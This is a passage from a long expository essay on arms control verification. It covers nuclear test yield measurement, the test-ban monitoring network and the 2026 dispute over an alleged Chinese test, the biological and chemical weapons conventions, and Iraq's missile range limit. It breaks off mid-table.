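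President Reagan wanted to base new verification rules on an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and equipment on the surface records how fast the cable shortens. Analysts estimate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration expected these estimates to be accurate within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, so the estimate for a 150-kiloton test would normally fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

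CORRTEX also had weaknesses. Near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The type of rock also affected accuracy. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, cable data from a 4.5-millisecond period gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons. A narrower period gave 60 kilotons, but analysts needed experience with similar tests to know which period to use.

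Seismologists could also improve on a factor of two by combining methods. Three independent methods, each good to a factor of two, would together reduce the random error to a factor of about 1.5. Calibrating the Soviet site, by recording explosions of known yield there, would reduce the total error to a factor of about 1.3. OTA therefore found that CORRTEX offered no significant advantage over well-calibrated seismology. It saw the cable as a good way to do the calibration, after which foreign teams would no longer need to visit the site.

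### The 1988 experiment and the 1990 protocols

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. CORRTEX measurements put the Nevada test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, according to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet seismic estimate, made by the method that American officials had called inadequate, was 140. The chief American negotiator said that the yield was clearly below the threshold. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, claimed in 2005 that the yield had been 180 kilotons. The expected error of CORRTEX is wide enough to include both 140 and 180, so its readings alone cannot rule out either figure.

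The two governments signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, and both treaties entered into force that December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the other side could send inspectors to any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and could measure the shock wave on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. Inspectors could collect rock samples and examine the container that held the device.

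The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the protocols took effect, so American teams never measured a Soviet test under the rules that the United States had spent years demanding. The United States tested more than a dozen times under the protocols, which gave Soviet and later Russian inspectors more opportunity to use their rights, at least for tests above the yields that triggered those rights.

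### Whether doubts about verification were a political tool

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over accuracy mainly served to delay a total test ban. In their view, the existing methods were good enough, and the agencies that judged whether a treaty could be verified were the same ones that wanted to keep testing. CORRTEX needs advance notice and a hole beside the bomb, so it is useless for finding secret tests. It suited those agencies because improving it would not bring a total ban any closer.

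Some of their evidence comes from inside the administration. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw CORRTEX's limitations as advantages, because time spent on it made demands for a total ban easier to resist. In 1987 the White House also rejected a congressional proposal to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, though Moscow seemed willing to accept them. In the same period, officials complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

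Senators hesitated to approve the 1974 treaty because they doubted the measurements. Without ratification, the data exchange that would have improved those measurements was delayed until June 1988.

Opponents of a total ban delayed ratification, but so did President Carter, who wanted to end all tests. He withdrew both treaties from the Senate because his administration feared that senators would attach conditions that blocked a total ban. Van der Vink and Paine also had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and both organisations had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

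Their technical claims do not depend on their authority, because OTA reached much the same conclusions. Their claim about motives is convincing for some officials, given what Gaffney wrote, but less convincing as an account of everyone who wanted on-site measurement. The United States had revised its site correction several times, so an official with no view on a total ban could reasonably have wanted the yield measured beside the bomb.

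### Weapons work under the limit

Between 1976 and ratification in 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. In most modern warheads, a small nuclear "primary" sets off a larger "secondary". Evernden and Marsh infer that primaries yield no more than about 10 to 30 kilotons, far below the limit. Richard Wagner, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1986 that designers could test the primary alone or with an altered secondary and be reasonably sure the weapon would work at full yield. More accurate missiles also reduced the need for very large warheads.

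Both countries therefore kept developing new weapons. Evernden and Marsh compared the yields of the two test programmes and concluded that Soviet designs were growing more sophisticated in the same way that American designs had five to ten years earlier. The treaty stopped the largest tests, but by 1974 both countries had nearly finished developing the warheads that required them.

A much lower limit would have restricted designers more. Harold Agnew, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told a congressman in 1977 that tests below five or ten kilotons could do little to improve a country's nuclear forces. By 1988, according to the *Executive Summary*, seismologists could with high confidence monitor tests above 10 kilotons, one-fifteenth of the limit in force.

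## The ban on all nuclear explosions

Seismologists checking the 150-kiloton limit had to distinguish a 150-kiloton test from a 200-kiloton one. A ban on all nuclear explosions removes the need to estimate yield, because an explosion of any size is a violation. The difficulty is then in detecting and identifying very small explosions, which may look like minor earthquakes or mining blasts, or may not register at all.

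The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but for warheads it works more like a ceiling on capability. The nuclear powers kept their weapons and laboratories but gave up the one experiment that shows whether a new design works.

### The inspection dispute of 1963

The talks that led to the 1963 treaty began as an attempt to end all tests. Governments could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water fairly easily from abroad, but seismologists could not yet reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would spy, and would accept only a few visits.

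Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough. President Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten. The United States lowered its demand to seven in early 1963, and neither side moved further. They also hadn't agreed on how an inspection would work, so a compromise of five might not have saved the ban. That summer they settled for a treaty that needed no inspectors, which meant leaving out underground tests. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground in the decades that followed.

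### From moratoria to a treaty

After the Cold War, governments had less need for new warheads, and several stopped testing without waiting for a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) dates the Soviet moratorium to October 1990 and the French one to April 1992. The United States last tested on 23 September 1992. Nine days later, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that barred tests until July 1993, and barred them again after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton repeatedly extended the pause, and in 1995 he committed to it until a treaty came into force. France broke its moratorium for a last series of tests, and both France and China stopped testing in 1996.

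Diplomats negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block agreement. India blocked it in August 1996. According to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

Each party promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", in the wording reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The phrase "any other nuclear explosion" rules out the peaceful explosions that had needed a separate treaty under the 150-kiloton limit. The treaty does not define an explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all understand the ban to cover any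 test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, which is known as the "zero-yield" standard. A laboratory may still crush plutonium with ordinary explosives, as long as any chain reaction dies out.

The line between legal and illegal experiments is a physical one, so negotiators did not have to bargain over a number as Nixon and Brezhnev's officials had. But an experiment just over the line releases so little energy that outsiders can hardly tell it from a legal one.

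The treaty takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Each therefore has a veto, and nine ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States.

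The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, partly because of doubts about monitoring. Approval needed a two-thirds majority, but only 48 senators voted in favor and 51 voted against. According to Kimball (2025), who directs the Arms Control Association, the current Trump administration has said it will not ask the Senate to reconsider.

Even so, most governments have behaved as if the treaty were in force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and September 2017, but none of the three had signed the treaty. In January 2026, the current period without a known nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945 (Lendon, 2026, *Good news*, CNN).

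The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing before the treaty existed, so it cannot be the only reason for the halt. The halt also preserved the lead of the United States, which had carried out 1,030 tests to China's 45. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. This explains American restraint better than Chinese restraint, because China had more to learn from further tests. China's long public adherence to the pause suggests that the political consequences of breaking it also matter.

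Resuming tests would take time, but the delay would not make the halt permanent. In 2002 the United States needed 24 to 36 months to conduct a test after deciding to, and officials planned to shorten that. France is the only one of the five powers to have formally closed its test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

### The International Monitoring System

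The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, already runs the treaty's monitoring network provisionally. The full network is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories.

| Kind of station | Planned number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Tremors in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |
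| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

By February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and running. Russia hosts 32 and still sends their data to Vienna, although it revoked its ratification.

For underground tests, analysts first have to distinguish explosions from a constant background of earthquakes, and *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (Hafemeister, 2007) explains how they do it. About 70 per cent of seismic events happen under the oceans, where analysts can rule out a nuclear test unless the hydroacoustic stations have detected an explosion. They also exclude events more than ten kilometres deep. For the remaining events, they compare compression waves with shear waves. An explosion pushes outward and produces strong compression waves, the P waves used to estimate yields, whereas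 an earthquake produces relatively more shear waves, which move the ground from side to side.

An event clearly identified as an explosion may not be nuclear, since a large chemical blast shakes the ground in much the same way. Radioactive gas or debris can show that the explosion was nuclear, but it takes one or two weeks to drift to a station, and a well-sealed underground test may not leak enough to detect. For explosions below a few kilotons, proof may therefore require a visit to the site.

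The planners originally wanted the network to detect explosions of one kiloton. A US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that the finished network would identify explosions in hard rock down to 0.1 kiloton anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, and down to 0.01 kiloton or less at Russia's Arctic test site. The CTBTO (2026) now gives a more cautious figure of about 0.5 kiloton. Both estimates may be right, because the panel assumed a complete network and favourable rock in well-covered regions, while the CTBTO's figure is for the whole world.

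Greater sensitivity also means more false alarms. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock produces a tremor of about magnitude 4, and a 0.03-kiloton explosion produces one of about magnitude 3. The world has about 7,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4 and 60,000 above magnitude 3, so an analyst looking for the smaller explosion has more than eight times as many events to sort through.

North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's main practical trial. The first, in October 2006, yielded only about 0.6 kiloton, and little more than half the planned stations were certified at the time. Seismometers in Asia, Australia, Europe and North America still detected it promptly, and the ratio of the waves clearly showed an explosion. The network also detected all five later tests. This is a good record for small explosions, but North Korea announced its tests and made no serious effort to hide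 them.

A government could try to hide a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle it, a method called decoupling. The 2002 panel thought that nobody could be confident of hiding a test of more than one or two kilotons this way. It also judged that America's adversaries could not significantly advance their weapons through tests too small to detect.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Kommersant correspondent Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the monitoring network will become more sensitive but will never detect explosions with yields near zero. For explosions that small, the treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections. In late 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, but no state can demand a real one until the treaty is in force.

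Much of the remaining gap in verification is political, because governments would have to let each other install instruments at their test sites. Hafemeister reports that instruments beside a test site could detect a yield equal to 10 kilograms of explosive, and that instruments two metres from an experiment could detect less than a gram without revealing weapon secrets.

### Weapons work without explosions

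When Clinton extended the American moratorium in 1993, he promised to find other ways to maintain confidence in the country's warheads. This became the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Technicians examine ageing warheads and replace parts, while designers use supercomputers to simulate explosions and check the results against data from old tests. In "subcritical" experiments, scientists use chemical explosives to put plutonium under great pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States carried out 28 of these between 1997 and August 2014, and Russia has reportedly done similar work. The Stockpile Stewardship Program's budget was about $8.8 billion in 2016.

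Some critics think this work undermines the ban. India objected in 1996 that countries with advanced laboratories could keep improving their arsenals while everyone else gave up the means to catch up. American plans gave this objection some support. In 2002 a senior Pentagon official said the government was considering modifying an existing weapon to destroy hard and deeply buried targets, but also promised to keep the moratorium.

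Supporters reply that Washington would not have given up testing without another way to maintain its warheads. The Congressional Research Service account supports this view, since Clinton paired the two decisions from the start. The 2002 panel found that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without periodic tests. But in 2007 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice would not guarantee the moratorium, because the United States might find a fault in a crucial warhead that it could not diagnose or repair without a test.

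The supporters have the better case on whether the ban could have survived, because a government that doubts its own warheads has a strong reason to test them. The critics are right that a limit on explosions does not stop weapons from improving. The limit probably does more to prevent radical new designs than refinements, since simulations are most reliable for designs similar to those already tested. For the same reason, the ban most restricts countries with few past tests to learn from.

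### The dispute over resuming tests, 2025–2026

In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would begin testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. It was not clear what he meant, as neither country had openly tested since the 1990s. A week after the announcement, President Putin told the Russian military to start preparing for tests of its own.

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said on 6 February 2026 that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests that broke the two countries' moratoria. His speech is printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). The United States had already accused Russia, in its compliance reports, of small tests that crossed the zero-yield line. DiNanno now accused China of preparing tests with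 yields in the hundreds of tons, of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and of using decoupling to conceal its activities.

The same day, Floyd replied that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion 720 kilometres away, at China's Lop Nur test site (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*). He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too small for its data to identify a cause.

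Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons of TNT in hard rock without muffling, by the 2002 panel's conversion. The explosion could have been perhaps hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if a large cavity muffled it, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The network's data therefore neither prove nor disprove the accusation. Data from other civilian seismic networks are also inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association.

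China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing. Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, told NPR that he took the charge seriously, partly because Lop Nur had been very active for years. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had secret intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The public evidence is too thin to establish a violation. This dispute, unlike the one in the 1980s, is over whether a nuclear explosion took place.

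Yeaw also said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests itself, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). In his speech, DiNanno had quoted Iklé on the need to respond to violations. Testing would be a response, but the United States would be acting on an event that nobody outside its government has confirmed, and it could lead every other nuclear power to abandon its restraint. Russia has promised "proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tests, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*.

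The United States has not yet carried out the threat. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground explosion in an experiment to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, but used only chemical explosives, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Visits that included the test sites could address some of the doubts about small explosions before the treaty enters into force. Trump, Xi and Putin met in November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not agree on any limits. As of early December 2026, no government has announced a nuclear test since North Korea's in September 2017, and nobody has independently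 confirmed a secret one.

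## The biological and chemical weapons conventions

The test ban sets its limit at a nuclear chain reaction, which monitors can try to detect with instruments. Biological and chemical weapons involve no comparable event before they are used, because most of the preparation resembles ordinary medicine, farming or industry. Governments therefore defined what is banned mainly by its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on purpose alone and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 adds lists of chemicals, limits on quantity and an international inspectorate.

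### The purpose test for biology

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of these weapons in war. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme, and Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*.

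*The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the treaty bans germs and toxins only if their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a deadly germ to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty sets no numerical limit on quantities.

The Biological Weapons Convention also bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes. Switzerland pointed out that hardly any equipment has only that use, and reserved the right to decide for itself what the ban covered. The United States objected that no country should decide this alone, and proposed judging items by their design. The ICRC notes that few items would meet the American criteria either.

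The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate mainly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted one. According to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Union did not accept on-site verification until the agreements of 1986 and 1987. The United States was willing to go without inspectors because it had already given up its own biological weapons and saw little military value in them. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

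### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders judged the value of these weapons differently. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says they decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a large new programme around genetic engineering. The programme began in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Zilinskas argues that scientists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering partly to bring the new methods into the country. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with thousands of staff.

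The first public sign of trouble was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 that killed more than 60 people. That November a Russian magazine blamed an explosion at a military facility. Soviet authorities told residents that the cause was contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, so the official story was plausible enough to divide Western experts. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet doctors shared information about the outbreak with the United States nine years after it happened, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident after thirteen.

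The most important evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in autumn 1992, according to CISSM (2013). Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992 and publicly admitted that it had violated the treaty, which had by then been in force for seventeen years. CISSM notes that this is the only such admission by a superpower about any arms control treaty since the Second World War. By the end of the 1980s, half a dozen or more other countries had decided to develop biological weapons.

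In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States unlimited access to its non-military biological sites. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that visitors could take samples, question staff and make recordings. The three governments left military sites to working groups. Few visits followed, and British ministers gave different totals. Hansard (1994) records five non-military sites visited since the agreement, while a later answer in Hansard gives four.

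*Nuclear blindness*, a study of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, reports that Western experts did not get into the Defence Ministry's facilities. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Zilinskas suspects that parts of the offensive programme survive, because of the secrecy around the military institutes and Putin's remarks about future weapons based on genetics. These are good reasons for suspicion, but a closed laboratory could be doing only defensive work.

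CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many had feared, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. The treaty probably did help, by making the weapons shameful to own. But the Soviet case shows that a large country could ignore it for two decades without penalty.

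### The rejected protocol of 2001

In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate additions to the treaty, and by 2001 the group had a full draft protocol. Under the draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of them, and could have investigated suspicious sites or outbreaks. On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no rewording would make it acceptable.

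Mahley's main objection was that the protocol would not catch violators. Far more sites could support a weapons programme than any government would declare, and a violator could work at an undeclared site or clean up before a visit. Visits might also expose drug companies' trade secrets and details of American biodefence work. The United States also worried about export controls, because some countries hoped to use the protocol to loosen them.

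Supporters of the protocol replied that it could be useful without detecting every violation. A government that could no longer hide weapons work inside a declared factory would have to build and run a secret site, which would cost more and give defectors more to report. Hosts could have covered sensitive equipment during visits, and chemical companies were already subject to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Critics of the American position also said that US negotiators had pressed for weaker visits and then complained that the resulting protocol was weak.

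The United States also had defensive projects that would have been awkward to explain. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small test plant made from commercial equipment. Officials said both were for defensive research. That may well be true, but an American inspector would have been alarmed to find the same things in Russia.

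Mahley was probably right that the protocol could not have established whether a country was complying. British and American experts who visited Biopreparat sites in 1991 had Pasechnik's account to guide them and still could not get their hosts to admit what the sites were for. But this does not show that having no inspections was better, because declarations and visits would have made it harder to use large, nominally civilian sites like those where Biopreparat did much of its work.

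### Verification talks in 2025 and 2026

The parties did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a new working group. In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) welcomed the political signal but reported that no expert expected AI alone to solve the verification problem. Some experts increasingly believe that true verification is impossible because biotechnology is dual-use.

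Little followed from the speech. At a side event in Geneva that December, the American official Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their voluntary reports, to flag worrying research and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that he mentioned verification again only at the end and did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea. AI could help analysts sort through evidence, but it would not give them access to a closed military laboratory.

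The draft report under negotiation would take the modest step of creating another working group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures that might or might not be legally binding. At the August 2026 session, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to everyone. By the end of that week, delegates had settled almost all of the text on what the verification talks could cover and had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the whole draft.

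Disagreement over the remaining text could still block the report, because the group decides by consensus and the treaty had 189 parties by mid-2025. Russia and Iran have raised objections at recent sessions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on the transfer of materials and technology as deeply contested. The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

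Success in December would therefore only start a new round of talks, 25 years after the last draft failed. Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid progress is unlikely. They expect the treaty will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Lists and quantities for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties. It begins with a purpose test much like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the type and amount must fit the stated purpose. The negotiators added three lists, called schedules, which sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Governments use the schedules to determine what they must declare, and inspectors use them to decide where to look.

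| Chemicals | Limit on quantity | A site must declare | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close relatives, with few or no peaceful uses | One tonne in total for each country | Nearly all production | Yes |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | None | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times the declaration level |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial uses | None | Production above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
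| Most other organic chemicals | None | Production above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some kinds | Above 200 tonnes a year |

The one-tonne limit lets a country do medical research and test gas masks and antidotes against real agents. A tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people but is very little for an army. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the treaty. A country that kept to the limit and then decided to rearm would have to produce almost its whole arsenal, which would give others time to notice.

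The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. At an industrial plant they compare records and equipment with the government's declaration, and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. A plant gets at least two days' notice if it handles Schedule 2 chemicals and five if it makes Schedule 3 chemicals. That notice gives a plant time to clean up, but a large production line is hard to disguise so quickly.

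Routine inspections cover only declared sites. The treaty also lets any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host can still cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours between arriving in the country and entering the site.

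No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though several have accused others of hiding chemical weapons. A government that requests one risks revealing how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared and may demand an inspection in return. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 countries chose a milder procedure and sent Russia written questions through the OPCW.

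### Declared stockpiles and Syria's hidden one

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the destruction of every stockpile that governments had declared. Inspectors verified the destruction, which took 26 years. Both the United States and Russia missed their deadlines, but no other treaty has verifiably eliminated so many weapons of mass destruction of one kind.

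The OPCW could only confirm the destruction of what governments had declared, and Syria had not declared everything. Syria joined the convention to avoid Western military strikes in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. An international mission oversaw the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by August 2014. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian government had kept using chemical weapons, including in attacks at Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in 2018 (Sio, 2026, *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

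Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government repeatedly obstructed inspectors, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports. In 2021, four years after the Ltamenah attack, the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

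After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets. Syria regained its vote in July. Forty-two munitions had been destroyed by August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

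Inspectors achieved much more in Syria than anyone had with the Soviet biological programme. They destroyed a declared arsenal within a year and documented violations while Assad was still in power. But access to the hidden sites depended on a change of government, as it largely had in Russia.

### How a list ages

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family. Skripal survived, but the agent later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list Novichok agents at the time, although the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed their existence in 1992, before the convention opened for signature.

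The attack was still illegal, because the purpose test covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. A government that held Novichok agents as weapons also had to declare and destroy them. But a government that claimed a peaceful purpose did not have to count these agents towards its one-tonne limit or declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals, so inspectors had little chance to test the claim.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 in 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. In November 2019 the parties agreed to changes based on both, the first amendments to the schedules. They took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and almost 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. Much of the new text describes whole families of chemicals, so that slightly altering one compound does not take it off the list.

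Part of the delay was deliberate. Would-be poisoners can learn what to look for from a published list of dangerous chemicals, and some Western governments had preferred not to discuss the Novichok agents in public. The list also needs revising as technology advances, as do limits on the speed of exported computers, and each revision to the list requires agreement among governments that may include the one under suspicion.

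Some chemicals that can be used as weapons will never be on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Syrian forces used chlorine as a weapon, but it is unscheduled because cities around the world use it to treat drinking water. Police may use tear gas, but its use as a method of warfare is illegal. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain endorsed a Ukrainian report of November 2026 which found that Russia was using such agents on the battlefield. A laboratory can identify tear gas in a sample, but investigators also need to show who used it and in what circumstances.

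The purpose test has aged much better than the schedules. Diplomats wrote the biological version before genetic engineering was practical, and it applies without amendment to the AI-designed viruses that the chair of the Geneva talks mentioned in August 2026. But it gives inspectors little to measure. They can weigh a Schedule 1 chemical and compare the total with the one-tonne limit, whereas under the biological treaty they would have to judge why a laboratory holds its agents.

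The chemical convention uses the purpose test to define what is banned and the lists to decide where inspectors go. Biologists could draw up a list of dangerous germs, and the 2001 draft protocol would have used one to decide which sites governments had to declare. A limit on quantity would be much less useful because germs, unlike chemicals, multiply. A government could keep a tiny stock for vaccine research and grow a large one after the inspectors had left.

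## Limits imposed on one country: Iraq's missiles and Iran's uranium

The ceilings on Iraq's missiles and Iran's uranium each applied to one country that other governments already distrusted, whereas the biological and chemical weapons conventions set the same rules for every member. The UN Security Council dictated Iraq's limit after the Gulf War of 1991. Iran negotiated its limits in 2015, though under heavy sanctions. Inspectors in both countries had much more access than the two conventions normally give.

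### Iraq's 150-kilometre limit

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the ceasefire terms, ordered Iraq to give up all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with their main parts and factories. Iraq could keep, build and improve shorter-range missiles, but it had to give up chemical and biological weapons entirely.

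The resolution gives no reason for the 150-kilometre limit. It was half the range of the Scud-B and a quarter of that of the Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version, so inspectors could easily tell the banned missiles of 1991 from the permitted ones. The limit also put Israel out of reach, whereas a 300-kilometre missile fired from Iraq's western corner could reach the Golan Heights, according to an analyst at the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

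Sanctions on Iraq's exports would end only when the UN Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. The Council also ordered long-term monitoring, which Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, described as open-ended until the Council decided otherwise. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate that worked in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Its predecessor, UNSCOM, had worked there from 1991 to 1998.

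### Simpler rules in place of range

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, more fuel or an engine that burns longer. Engineers could therefore keep a test flight under the 150-kilometre limit by adding weight or shutting the engine off early, then later remove the weight or let the engine burn longer. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) concludes that range alone is not enough to judge a missile still under development.

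The monitoring plan the Council approved in October 1991 dealt with part of this problem by banning any delivery system capable of flying more than 150 kilometres, whatever its payload. Inspectors still had to judge what a missile was capable of, so they added rules about features they could measure directly.

| Rule | What it restricted |
|---|---|
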